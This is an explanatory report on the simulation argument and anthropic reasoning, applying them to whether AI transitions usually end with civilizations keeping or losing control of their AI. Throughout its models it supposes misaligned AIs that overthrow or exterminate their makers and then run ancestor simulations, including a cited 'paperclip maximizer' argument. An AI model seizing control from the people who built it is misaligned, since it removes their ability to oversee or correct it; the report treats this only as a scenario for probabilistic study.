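# If our world is a simulated AI transition, what would that say about how AI transitions usually end?

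## Why might we be in a simulation, and what does an AI transition have to do with it?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we experience runs on somebody's computer. It resembles older puzzles, such as Descartes' deceiving demon or the brain in a vat, which are meant to make us doubt what we know. The modern argument instead draws conclusions about our own position from ordinary beliefs about where technology is heading. A simulator is whoever runs a simulation, which could be a descendant of people like those inside it, an alien or an AI. Base reality is the world that isn't simulated. Simulators may live in a simulation too, so there may be several levels, with base reality at the bottom.

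An AI transition is the period in which a civilization builds AI more capable than itself and thereby largely settles its long-run future. Some philosophers and AI researchers think we live shortly before or during one. Some also think simulators would have particular reasons to simulate periods like this. If both views are right, the possibility that we are in a simulation might be evidence about whether unsimulated civilizations usually keep or lose control of the AI they build.

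### Bostrom's trilemma

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind, with enough of its surroundings that nobody inside notices anything odd, would take very roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The simulation could omit most physical detail. The inside of the Earth needs no fine structure, distant stars need only a compressed sketch, and microscopic detail can be added when somebody looks through a microscope. A computer with the mass of a large planet, based on already proposed designs, might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so even at the top of Bostrom's estimate it could simulate all of human history in a millionth of a second.

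Bostrom uses the term "ancestor simulation" for a detailed simulation of the simulators' own past, or of a variation on it, with conscious inhabitants. He assumes that a mind depends on the computations a brain performs, not on the carbon it is made of. If so, a program that reproduced a brain's structure in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would have experiences. He grants that this assumption is not entirely uncontroversial.

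Now suppose that civilizations like ours often grow up to own such machines, and that some of them spend a sliver of their resources on ancestor simulations. People with experiences like ours would then live overwhelmingly inside simulations. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- almost no civilization at our level survives to technological maturity, which he calls the "posthuman" stage;
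- almost no mature civilization runs a significant number of ancestor simulations;
- almost everyone with our kind of experiences lives in a simulation.

The argument doesn't establish which one is true. Universal lack of interest is a demanding condition, because a few enthusiasts with planet-sized computers could simulate all the people the argument needs. Almost every mature civilization would have to lose the desire to run such simulations completely, or ban them and enforce the ban on everyone with the resources to break it.

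In 2003, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the argument's three possibilities. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to name a figure. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, published in *Analysis*, attributes an estimate of about 20% to Bostrom's earlier work and one of roughly 25% to the philosopher David Chalmers. The paper argues that mature civilizations would refrain from running simulations for fear that simulations nested inside simulations would get everyone shut down. Other critics doubt that anyone inside a simulation could know enough about the outside to make the argument.

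### The fraction of simulated observers

Behind the trilemma stands a short formula. Let f be the share of civilizations that reach maturity and choose to simulate, and let N be the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these runs. (Bostrom splits f into two factors, one for surviving and one for being interested.) Each civilization in base reality contributes one unsimulated history and, on average, fN simulated ones. If every history holds about the same number of people, that number cancels, and the fraction of people who live in simulations is

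f_sim = fN / (fN + 1)

If only one civilization in a thousand both matures and runs simulations, and each of those runs a million, then fN is 1,000 and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. At a million simulations each, f would have to fall to one in a million for the odds of being simulated to be even. A million is a modest number by Bostrom's estimates, since one planetary computer could run that many in a second.

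N includes only simulations with a full population. Bostrom also considers simulations with a single conscious inhabitant, but he points out that these would have to outnumber full ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

If 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and nothing in our experience indicates which group we belong to, Bostrom holds that we should be 99.9% confident that we are simulated. He compares this to knowing what percentage of people carry a stretch of "junk" DNA with no visible effects. Someone who hasn't been tested should take that percentage as their own chance of carrying it. We might be the originals, living before anybody has built the computers. But simulated people also see a world without such computers, so if everyone in our position concluded that they were originals, almost everyone would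 be wrong.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrects an error in the formula, which assumes that histories are about equally populous. Suppose there are only two civilizations. In one, 1,000 trillion people live without the civilization ever reaching maturity. The other matures after 100 billion people have lived, then runs 1,000 simulations of its past. With f at one half and N at 1,000, the formula puts the fraction of people who are simulated at 99.8%. But there are 100 trillion simulated people and slightly more than 1,000 trillion unsimulated ones, so the true fraction is about 9%.

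Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent patches. One adds the assumption that civilizations that never run simulations don't have astronomically more people before maturity than those that do. The argument still works if they have up to a million times as many. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need more than 100 million billion to exceed that limit. At a steady population of 20 billion, they would have to go about 100 million years without either dying out or maturing.

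The other patch counts only people at our own point in history, defined, for example, by birth rank relative to the first one-megahertz processor. Any history that gets far enough contains exactly one person whose birth was, say, the billionth closest to that event, so counting such people amounts to counting histories, however long the dull stretches before or after. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* claims that both patched versions still contain errors, discovered in an attempt to formalize them. It repairs the arguments but concludes that the repaired versions are much less impressive than the originals appeared.

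Counting people at one point in history is also the natural method for questions about AI. Here we count transition-era observers, meaning conscious beings, simulated or not, whose experience is of living shortly before or during an AI transition. A civilization that farmed for ten million years before it built a computer gets no extra weight for those years.

### Three ways a transition can end

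Bostrom's formula puts every mature civilization in one box. For AI the box needs dividing, according to who holds power afterwards.

Base transitions can end in three ways, whose shares a, m and x add up to one. In an aligned outcome (a), the civilization's own values steer its future. In a misaligned outcome (m), an AI with other values is in control and lasts. In a no-successor outcome (x), nobody is left who can run simulations. The aligned category includes civilizations that could run simulations but decide not to. An AI that overthrows its makers and then destroys itself counts as no-successor because it does not last. Only x could help explain the Great Filter, whatever it is that keeps visibly expanding civilizations rare, because a lasting AI could expand as visibly as the people it replaced.

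The word "posthuman" does not distinguish a from m. In 2003 Bostrom wrote of humankind acquiring advanced capabilities and of "descendants" running the simulations, which suggests heirs of some sort. But his 2011 paper with Kulczycki defines the posthuman stage only by technology, as a state in which the technologies we can already see are physically feasible exist, including powerful simulation. An AI that had exterminated its makers could satisfy that definition, and it could run ancestor simulations too, since its makers are part of its past. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom likewise expects the simulators to be a "technologically mature superintelligent civilization", a description that does not require its members to descend from anyone biological.

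The trilemma's implications depend on how the possibility of extinction is worded. In the 2003 version, the possibility is that the human species dies out before the posthuman stage. If AIs replaced their makers everywhere, practically every species like ours would die out this way, but the AIs could still run enormous numbers of simulations. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, a reply to a critic, refers instead to civilizations going extinct before technological maturity. That wording fits AI better, as long as an AI successor counts as a continuation of the civilization. On this reading, the surviving fraction in Bostrom's formula is a + m among civilizations that reach a transition. Evidence that many civilizations mature is therefore not by itself evidence that their makers stay in charge.

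Bostrom allows in his FAQ that our simulators might resemble some extraterrestrial species more than they resemble us. He adds that whoever built the computer is our home civilization by definition. He concentrates on ancestor simulations because the reasoning is more secure when the people being compared are alike.

### Reasoning from the fact that you exist

Going from "99.9% of people like me are simulated" to "I am probably simulated" assumes we already know the fraction. To learn how transitions usually end, we have to compare theories of reality that differ in how many people exist, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. Most of the disagreement is between two rules.

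Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a chosen reference class of observers within your world. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, introduces it with a dungeon of 100 prisoners, 90 in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in red ones. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they predict. SIA gives the same answer in the dungeon because the number of prisoners is fixed.

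The rules give different answers in "God's coin toss", a thought experiment that Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, adopted from earlier writers. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

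Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number, because the coin is fair. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, your chance was 10 in 1,000, or 0.01. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), about 0.99.

Under SIA, you first weight each outcome by its population, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads (about 0.99 to 0.01) before you look at your room number. The room number then favours heads by 100 to one, as before, so the two factors cancel and the probability of heads is 1/2. More simply, ten people are in the first ten rooms whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the coin is fair.

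Olum defends the SIA answer by comparing the story to two laboratory versions. If the experimenter draws her subjects at random from a huge pool, being drawn is evidence for tails, and everyone agrees that the final probability of heads is 1/2. If she guarantees you a place whatever the coin does, the probability is 0.99. But she cannot promise everybody a place, and Olum sees no reason to think that God had to create you in particular. He also notes that SSA makes the answer depend on who belongs to the reference class. With chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000, the probability of heads is 0.99 if they belong to it and 1/2 if they don't.

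The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists are about to test two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who relies on SIA advises them not to spend money on the test, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd. Some defenders of SIA accept it anyway because they think the alternatives to SIA are worse, and the debate remains unsettled.

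The choice between SSA and SIA greatly affects your credence that you are simulated. Suppose you give equal credence to two hypotheses about base reality, both with the same number of AI transitions. In the first, nobody ever runs simulations. In the second, there are 1,000 simulated transition-era observers for every unsimulated one. Under SSA, with transition-era observers as the reference class, you still give the hypotheses equal credence, and your credence that you are simulated is just under 50%. Under SIA, you favour the second hypothesis by 1,001 to one, and your credence that you are simulated rises to 99.8%.

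### Who simulates, and how transitions end

The main reason to expect simulators to choose AI transitions is that so much depends on them. Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series on Cold Takes argues that this century could be the most important ever for humanity, most likely because of advanced AI. Anyone curious about how history might have gone differently would look hardest at such a period. The online essay *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* suggests that a powerful AI might rerun the period of its own creation to learn about other AIs it could meet, though the essay calls this part of its case shaky. Limits on computing power are another reason. Bostrom notes that simulating even one mature civilization might take too much computing power, so simulators may stop a run around when its inhabitants begin building enormous computers of their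 own.

None of this settles who the simulators are, which is a separate question from how transitions in base reality usually end. Suppose that out of 100 base transitions, 10 end aligned, 85 end misaligned and 5 leave no successor. If each aligned civilization runs 1,000 equally populous simulations of the period and each misaligned AI runs 20, there are 10,000 simulations run by aligned civilizations and 1,700 run by misaligned AIs. About 85% of simulated transition-era observers then have simulators who kept control of their AI, even though 85% of base transitions end in loss of control. If the misaligned AIs also run 1,000 simulations each, the simulators are AIs in 89% of cases, with no change in how the 100 base transitions ended.

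## Does being simulated show that civilizations usually survive?

If we live in a simulation, somebody survived long enough to build it, but it doesn't follow that most civilizations survive. Arguments about how many survive usually start from the fact that we see no signs of other civilizations in the night sky.

### The Great Filter

A civilization that spread from star to star for millions of years would probably leave marks visible from far away, but astronomers have found none. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson inferred that something makes it extremely unlikely for any given star to give rise to lasting, expanding life. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. It might be one improbable step or several, anywhere between dead matter and the settlement of other galaxies. The filter is early if the hard steps are behind us, such as the origin of life or of intelligence, and late if they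 lie between our stage and settling other stars.

Even a small part of the filter would be bad news if it lay ahead. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, measures the filter in powers of ten and calculates that if a tenth of it lies ahead, our chance of starting a visible wave of colonization is below 1%. (This implies a total filter of more than 20 powers of ten, so fewer than one star in 10²⁰ produces such a wave.) If a tenth does lie ahead, we probably won't survive long enough to choose whether to colonize space, or else our descendants will stop every would-be colonist forever.

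Let p_d be the chance that a given star produces a civilization at our stage, and p_e the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand between galaxies. We can infer from the empty sky that p_d × p_e is tiny, but not which of the two is small. Suppose you start with a 30% credence that civilizations often reach our stage and then expand, 10% that they often reach it and then die out (a late filter), and 60% that they rarely reach it (an early filter). The empty sky rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two in the same ratio of one to six, so your credence in a late filter rises only from 10% to about 14%. An early filter could easily explain the empty sky because biologists know so little about how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that this uncertainty spans more than 200 powers of ten.

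### Why SIA puts the filter ahead of us

Under SIA, the empty sky is a much worse sign for our future. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) shows why with a model of three planets and three stages: life, a technological civilization like ours, and galactic colonization. The model has three equally likely worlds. Exactly one planet reaches the last stage in each, but the worlds differ in where the filter falls.

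- If the filter comes before life, one planet passes through all three stages and the others stay dead. That makes three inhabited stages in total, one of them like ours.
- If it comes between life and technology, all three planets have life and one goes further. There are five inhabited stages, one of them like ours.
- If it comes after technology, all three planets reach our stage and one goes further. There are seven inhabited stages, three of them like ours.

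Grace first weights the worlds by population, which gives a ratio of 3:5:7. Because we are at the middle stage, the ratio then becomes 1:1:3, which raises the chance that the filter is ahead of us from a third to 60%. With a million planets instead of three, the ratio would be 1:1:1,000,000.

In terms of the two probabilities, a world with ten times the p_d has ten times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA makes it ten times as likely. But the sky holds the product p_d × p_e down, so whatever p_d gains, p_e must lose. Mark Xu and Carl Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post that Xu wrote from interviews with Shulman, illustrate the effect with a product of about 10⁻¹⁰. They assume you have no idea how it divides, so that p_d is as likely to lie in any one factor-of-ten interval between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 as in any other. Weighting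 each value by p_d then gives the following credences:

| p_d, chance of reaching our stage | p_e, chance of then expanding | Credence before SIA | Credence after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 9% |
| The seven intervals between | 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 | 70% | 1% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 to 1 | 10% | about one in a billion |

A civilization like ours has a decent chance of expanding only in the last row. Xu and Shulman add that the model is too simple at very high values of p_d, since such values would put many civilizations close to us, and we don't see any. SIA therefore favors the highest p_d that doesn't make an empty-looking galaxy very unlikely.

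Strong prior confidence in a bright future does little to prevent a pessimistic conclusion. In a passage that Xu and Shulman quote, Grace considers someone who gives a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter lies ahead and is otherwise sure that at most one power of ten does. For a filter of 22 powers of ten, p_d is 10⁻¹¹ if half of it lies ahead and 10⁻²¹ if only one power of ten does. The first hypothesis therefore predicts ten billion times as many civilizations at our stage, which turns odds of a billion to one against it into ten to one in its favour.

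The result was unwelcome to Hanson, who had adopted SIA partly because it blocks an older doomsday argument about the total number of people who will ever live. If that total were huge, we would be very early, so our position favours a smaller total, much as being in one of the first ten rooms favours heads in God's coin toss. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a defence of SIA published in *Synthese*, explains that SIA exactly cancels this shift towards a smaller total, as it cancels the shift towards heads in the coin toss.

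The cancellation works because the number of people in your position is the same whether the total is small or large. But it fails when comparing a late filter with an early one, because they predict different numbers of civilizations at our stage. Grace makes this comparison in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. In *Very Bad News* (2010), Hanson responded that he had "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve refuges.

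Rejecting SIA doesn't fully remove the problem. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her honours thesis, Grace finds that SSA also points towards larger filters ahead. So does full non-indexical conditioning, a rule that has you condition on everything you know, including that somebody with exactly your memories exists, without treating yourself as a random draw. In the three-planet model, SSA's result depends on the reference class. If the class covers all three stages, the share of observers at our stage is 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 in the three worlds, which raises the chance that the filter is ahead from one third to about 45%, compared with 60% under SIA. If the class contains only civilizations at our stage, every world fits our position equally well and the chance stays at one third.

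The number of civilizations matters even though we know enough about our planet to pick it out from every other in the observable universe. Suppose there are four planets, of which exactly one has life if the filter is early and all four do if it is late. The chance that Earth is inhabited, and so that you exist, is 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one. Your existence therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though there is at most one of you either way. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* first defended and then withdrew the natural objection that extra civilizations elsewhere shouldn't matter because they couldn't have our experiences.

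*SIA won't doom you* objects more convincingly that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. The empty sky is evidence only about civilizations that arose early enough for us to see what became of them. If many civilizations are only now reaching our stage, p_d could be high today without a late filter. The doomsday conclusion then requires the further assumption that a universe with many civilizations now probably also had many a few million years ago. That seems a fair assumption for stars of similar ages.

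### What changes if civilizations simulate their past

All these calculations count only people who evolved on planets. Xu and Shulman call this a hidden premise, because an expanding civilization could create far more people at our stage inside computers than nature does.

The argument compares two pictures of base reality. In the doomsday picture, primitive civilizations are common and almost all of them fail to expand. In the other, at least some civilizations expand and spend a small fraction of their resources simulating people like us. Suppose the second picture yields a trillion times as many observers in our apparent situation per galaxy as the first. Then the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours it by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Someone who started with odds of a billion to one against the second picture would end up favouring it by 1,000 to one.

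Doubts about whether simulated people would be conscious, or whether the computers are feasible, don't help much either. If those doubts are wrong, the number of observers is enormous, and SIA multiplies even a small chance of that by the enormous number. The trillion itself is only an illustration. But anybody who accepts the doomsday argument has already let SIA overrule ordinary judgments about risk and space travel, and Xu and Shulman see no consistent reason to stop at simulations. They credit a similar argument to an earlier paper by Shulman and Bostrom, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

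Xu and Shulman examine what follows from SIA but do not endorse it as a basis for decisions. They say they would prefer something closer to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which is a way to choose when others may be facing the same choice, without first settling the probability of being any one of them.

We can also infer less about survival from their reversal than it might seem. SIA favours hypotheses with more simulated observers, and the number of those observers depends on how much of base reality's matter and energy is available for computing. Once there are enough expanding civilizations to claim nearly all of it, adding more barely increases the resources available. Xu and Shulman estimate that this takes about one expanding civilization for each region that such a civilization could reach. SIA thus favours a product p_d × p_e high enough to produce that many civilizations,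 almost regardless of how the product is split between the two factors.

A region of 10²⁰ stars could produce one expanding civilization if p_d = 10⁻²⁰ and p_e = 1, in which case the only civilization that reaches our stage succeeds. It could equally do so if p_d = 10⁻¹⁰ and p_e = 10⁻¹⁰, in which case ten billion civilizations reach our stage and all but one fail. The second case has more unsimulated people, but if simulated people outnumber them by a factor like Xu and Shulman's trillion, the difference barely changes the total number of people. A high p_d remains possible under the reversal, but is no longer favored.

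### Three questions with three answers

Some of the confusion over this result comes from mixing up different questions. The top comment under Xu and Shulman's post separates three that matter here: whether we live in a simulation; whether, if we do, base reality has a large late filter; and whether it has one if we don't, in which case base reality is our own world.

To see how the answers can differ, suppose that three hypotheses about base reality are equally likely and that every history, simulated or not, has the same number of people at our stage.

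| Hypothesis | Unsimulated histories at our stage | Simulated histories at our stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early filter: one civilization reaches our stage and expands | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Late filter, one survivor: 1,000 reach our stage and one expands | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Late filter, no survivors: 1,000 reach our stage and none expands | 1,000 | 0 |

Under SIA, we weight each row by its total. The first two rows get about 50% each and the third gets about 0.05%, so universal failure is almost excluded. The chance that we are simulated is 2,000,000 out of 2,002,001, or 99.9%.

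If we are simulated, only the right-hand column matters. In that column, the first two rows are exactly even and the third is impossible. We learn that somebody expanded, but not whether the survivor was the only civilization to get this far or the one lucky case in 1,000, so the comment's answer to the second question is "not necessarily".

If we aren't simulated, only the middle column matters, so the ratio becomes 1:1,000:1,000 and a late filter is 99.95% likely. Without the simulated copies, we are counting the same people Grace counted, so the doomsday argument applies in full. Xu and Shulman's reversal works by making it improbable that we are in base reality, and it doesn't improve our prospects if we are.

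Readers of the post disagreed about which of these questions matters. The commenter thinks the second almost never bears on a decision, because it isn't about our own world. One person replied, as an initial reaction, that the second is relevant and the third is not. Another defended the third, arguing that if our choices matter far more when we are unsimulated, and we care more about the rest of the universe than about our own lives, then in practice we should give the unsimulated case more weight than its probability alone would justify.

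That disagreement is about what to do. The second question matters more for learning how AI transitions in base reality usually end, supposing that we are simulated, and SIA leaves it nearly open. In the second row of the table, 99.9% of the civilizations that reach our stage never expand. If they all fail by dying out in their AI transitions, the no-successor share x is 99.9%, but people in the simulations could not tell this from a base reality in which x is zero by anything they see.

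### An AI that expands has passed the filter

A late filter has to explain why nothing expands through the universe. An AI that destroys its makers would explain this only if the AI doesn't expand either. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* concludes that AI is "certainly not a great filter", since an AI would likely spread through the universe itself. "Certainly" is a little strong, because a lasting AI might prefer to stay at home. But a civilization that kept control of its AI might also stay at home, and the sky would look equally empty in both cases.

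The probability p_e therefore has to cover expansion by a civilization or by an AI that replaced it. Calculations about the filter already work this way. Xu and Shulman quote a 2021 example by Olson and Ord, which starts with equal credence in two speeds at which an ambitious civilization could spread, 10% and 90% of the speed of light. Slow expansion leaves more planets untouched, so about 1,000 times as many civilizations could have reached our stage by now, and SIA makes you 99.9% confident in the slow view. The calculation is the same whether the expanders are organisms or the machines that replaced them.

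If we are in base reality and the filter is ahead, the doomsday answer means we should expect neither our descendants nor our AI to fill the galaxies. It therefore favors extinction without a successor, or a future in which we stay near home, over a takeover by an AI that goes on to colonize space.

In the simulated case, the survivor could be of either kind. If the one civilization that expands in each of the table's first two rows had lost control of its AI beforehand, and the AI had run the million simulations instead, every number would be the same.

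## Does the existence of simulations favour aligned or misaligned endings?

Whoever simulates AI transitions has presumably come through one, either as a civilization that kept control or as the AI that took over. To find out whether simulations are evidence for one ending over the other, we need to count each group's simulations separately. The model of shares and rates below is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

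### What exactly is the evidence?

The mere existence of simulations is almost no evidence about alignment. Suppose base reality contains only ten AI transitions, nine in ten transitions leave a successor of some kind, and half of all successors run simulations. The chance that at least one of the ten leads to simulations is then 99.7%, whether the successors are mostly civilizations or mostly escaped AIs.

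Seeing simulations created in our own world wouldn't help much either. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) disputes the common view that this should make us more confident that we are simulated. He imagines that people in base reality create 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more, and that the process stops there. Of the resulting 10,101 worlds, 10,100 are simulated. But only 101 worlds contain simulations, and one of those is base reality. If you learn that your world contains simulations, the odds that you are simulated therefore fall from 10,100:1 to 100:1.

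The fact that could tell us something is that we ourselves are simulated, if we are. The rest of the calculation supposes this.

### Counting simulations by who runs them

Take a large number of base transitions, each with the same number of people. A share a of them end aligned, a share m end misaligned, and a share x leave no successor. The simulation rate s_A is the number of simulated transition-era observers that an average aligned outcome produces for each observer in its own base transition. The rate s_M is the same figure for misaligned outcomes. For every unsimulated transition-era observer there are then a × s_A simulated ones with aligned simulators and m × s_M with misaligned simulators. If nothing you can see tells you which group you belong to, the odds are

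aligned simulators : misaligned simulators = (a × s_A) : (m × s_M)

Each rate is an average over every outcome of its kind, including those that produce no simulations. If nine out of ten aligned civilizations ban simulations and the tenth runs 10,000 fully populated ones, s_A is 1,000.

Turchin, Batin and colleagues argue in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) that we are more likely to be simulated by aliens than by our descendants, because any civilization trying to explain why it sees no others has a reason to simulate other species. An alien civilization that kept control of its AI and simulates human transitions adds to s_A just as our descendants would.

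Simulations can run simulations of their own. Turchin and colleagues describe a simulated 23rd century that runs thousands of simulated 22nd centuries, each of which runs thousands of 21st centuries, so a single simulated 23rd century produces millions of worlds like ours. We count everyone simulated in such a chain under the outcome in base reality that started it. "Our simulators" therefore means the ones in base reality, who might have quite different values from whoever runs our world directly.

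### From the simulators to the usual ending

The odds formula takes the shares as given. To see whether being simulated favours one set of shares over another, we need to compare hypotheses. Let S stand for the total number of simulated transition-era observers per unsimulated one:

S = a × s_A + m × s_M

Suppose for now that every hypothesis has the same number of base transitions. SIA favours hypotheses in proportion to how many people they put in your situation, so if you suppose you are simulated, you weight each hypothesis by S. Under SSA, with transition-era observers as the reference class, you reason as if you were picked at random from 1 + S people, S of whom are simulated, so you weight each hypothesis by S / (1 + S).

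The table shows what follows from three pairs of simulation rates if you start out finding two hypotheses equally likely. Under H1, transitions usually go well (a = 0.8, m = 0.1, x = 0.1). Under H2, they usually end in loss of control (a = 0.1, m = 0.8, x = 0.1).

| | Both rates 1,000 | s_A = 10, s_M = 1,000 | s_A = 1,000, s_M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S under H1 | 900 | 108 | 801 |
| S under H2 | 900 | 801 | 108 |
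| Credence in H2 under SIA | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Credence in H2 under SSA | 50% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Simulated observers with misaligned simulators, if H1 is true | 11% | 93% | 0.1% |
| Simulated observers with misaligned simulators, if H2 is true | 89% | 99.9% | 7% |

If both kinds of successor simulate equally often, being simulated doesn't favour H1 or H2 under either rule, because 90% of transitions leave a successor under both hypotheses.

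In the second column, misaligned AIs simulate 100 times as much as aligned civilizations. S is then 8 + 100 = 108 under H1 and 1 + 800 = 801 under H2, so SIA favours H2 by 801 to 108, a credence of 88%. If the rates are swapped, SIA gives 88% to H1, the hypothesis that transitions usually go well.

Under SSA, the odds between H1 and H2 hardly change in any column. With the rates in the second column, 108 out of every 109 transition-era observers are simulated under H1 and 801 out of 802 under H2, so you would expect to find yourself simulated in either case.

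### The simulators can be untypical

As in the earlier example of 100 base transitions, the simulators can be untypical. In the second column, if H1 is true, 93% of simulated observers are simulated by a misaligned AI, although only 10% of transitions end in loss of control. The third column shows the opposite case under H2. We could therefore correctly identify who our simulators are and still not know how transitions usually end.

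Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, argue that our universe is probably a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", which is a stock name for a powerful AI that spends everything it can reach on some goal its makers never intended. They rest the claim on four premises:

1. We are likely to create such an AI.
2. Humans are fairly typical of species that reach our level of technology, so such AIs often come into being.
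3. Such an AI will devote significant resources to working out what other superintelligences it will eventually meet.
4. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

In this notation, the first two premises mean that m is large, the third means that s_M is large, and the fourth is the counting rule. The argument assumes a high rate of misalignment, so its conclusion can't be used as new evidence for that rate. The conclusion also follows from weaker assumptions. If s_M is 100 times s_A, misaligned simulators outnumber aligned ones in the count whenever m is more than a hundredth of a.

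One commenter on the post objected that the argument gave him no reason to change his probability of alignment, because some expanding superintelligences would be aligned and any of them would want accurate expectations about the others. If aligned and misaligned superintelligences want this equally and act on it equally, the two rates are equal and he is right, whichever anthropic rule he uses. If the rates differ a lot, he is right only if he rejects SIA.

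An older argument for unequal rates concerns suffering. Turchin and colleagues reason that most benevolent AIs would refuse to recreate a past full of dying children, so our simulator, if we have one, is probably more or less indifferent to suffering. They accept that this lowers the chance that we are simulated, perhaps from 99.999% to 99.9%. On those figures, S falls about a hundredfold, from roughly 100,000 to roughly 1,000, so benevolent AIs would have run about 99% of the simulations if they had been willing. In this example, benevolent AIs could still be the large majority of successors in base reality, without simulating anyone.

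An aligned simulator might not be benevolent, since a civilization could keep control of its AI and still be indifferent to the pain of simulated people. So if suffering is evidence of an uncaring simulator, it is weaker evidence of a misaligned one. How much weaker depends on how often civilizations that keep control of their AI are kind.

### How far the evidence can move you

SIA can't produce the enormous shifts in belief here that it does in arguments about the Great Filter, because only the ratio of s_M to s_A matters. Multiplying both simulation rates by a trillion makes S a trillion times larger under both H1 and H2, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

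Even an extreme ratio of misaligned to aligned simulation rates has a limited effect. H2 has eight times as many misaligned outcomes as H1, so the odds can shift by at most a factor of eight. Starting from even credences, SIA gives H2 63% if misaligned AIs simulate twice as much as aligned civilizations, 82% if they simulate ten times as much, and 88% if they simulate 100 times as much. The maximum is 89%, which applies if aligned civilizations never simulate anything. Someone who began with nine-to-one odds in favour of H1 would end up at 55% for H1 with the rates in the second column.

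SIA counts more strongly against confident optimism. If we change H1 so that only one transition in a thousand ends misaligned (a = 0.899, m = 0.001, x = 0.1) and keep the same rates, S is about 10, compared with 801 for H2, and SIA moves the odds towards H2 by a factor of 80. A confident pessimist would face an equally large shift towards optimism if aligned civilizations ran the most simulations.

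Ratios of 100 or more are easy to imagine, but it is hard to say which way they would go. Turchin and colleagues guess how many simulations various purposes would need. An AI that consulted simulated people about human values might need only a few, while a benevolent AI that wanted every hostile AI to suspect it was in a simulation might need trillions. So although the paper expects benevolent AIs to hold back because the simulations would involve suffering, it also describes one reason for them to run more than anyone else.

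Even if the rates are equal within each hypothesis, neutrality also requires that they not depend on which hypothesis is true. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, a follow-up by Miller and Turchin, suggests that a simulator could learn a lot from cataloguing the births of such AIs if civilizations like ours routinely build them. Suppose the rate for both kinds of successor is 1,000 under H1 but 2,000 under H2, because there are more dangerous AIs from other civilizations to study. S is then 900 under H1 and 1,800 under H2, and SIA gives H2 67% even though aligned and misaligned successors behave identically. Their earlier post describes a different dependence, in which simulators would run more variants when the range of possible AIs is wider. On that view, a world where transitions go either way about equally often might be simulated more than one where H1 or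 H2 is true.

### Where the two rules part

The result that SSA barely favours either hypothesis depends on simulations being plentiful. If the rates in the second column are 1,000 times lower, at 0.01 and 1, S is 0.108 under H1 and 0.801 under H2. About 10% of transition-era observers are then simulated under H1 and 44% under H2, so finding yourself simulated is evidence for H2, and SSA gives H2 a probability of 82%. However, with rates this low, you probably aren't simulated.

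Under SSA, learning that you were in base reality would also be evidence about alignment. With the original rates of 10 and 1,000, only one observer in 109 is unsimulated under H1 and one in 802 under H2, so the discovery would favour H1 by 802 to 109, giving it a probability of 88%. Under SIA the same discovery would leave H1 and H2 equally likely, because both contain the same number of unsimulated people. Learning that you are simulated is therefore the stronger evidence about alignment under SIA, while learning that you are not is the stronger evidence under SSA.

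A result of Thomas's helps to locate the disagreement. He proves that, if your evidence amounts to membership of a suitable reference class, the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people you would expect if you weren't simulated. His example has two possibilities. Under A there are no simulated people, and under B there are 100 for every unsimulated person. Suppose that, if you took yourself to be unsimulated, you would give A 90% and B 10%. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. And the odds that you are simulated are indeed 10 to 1:

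- "A, and I am unsimulated" is nine times as likely as "B, and I am unsimulated".
- "B, and I am simulated" is 100 times as likely as "B, and I am unsimulated", because B contains 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one.
- The comparison is therefore 100 to 9 + 1.

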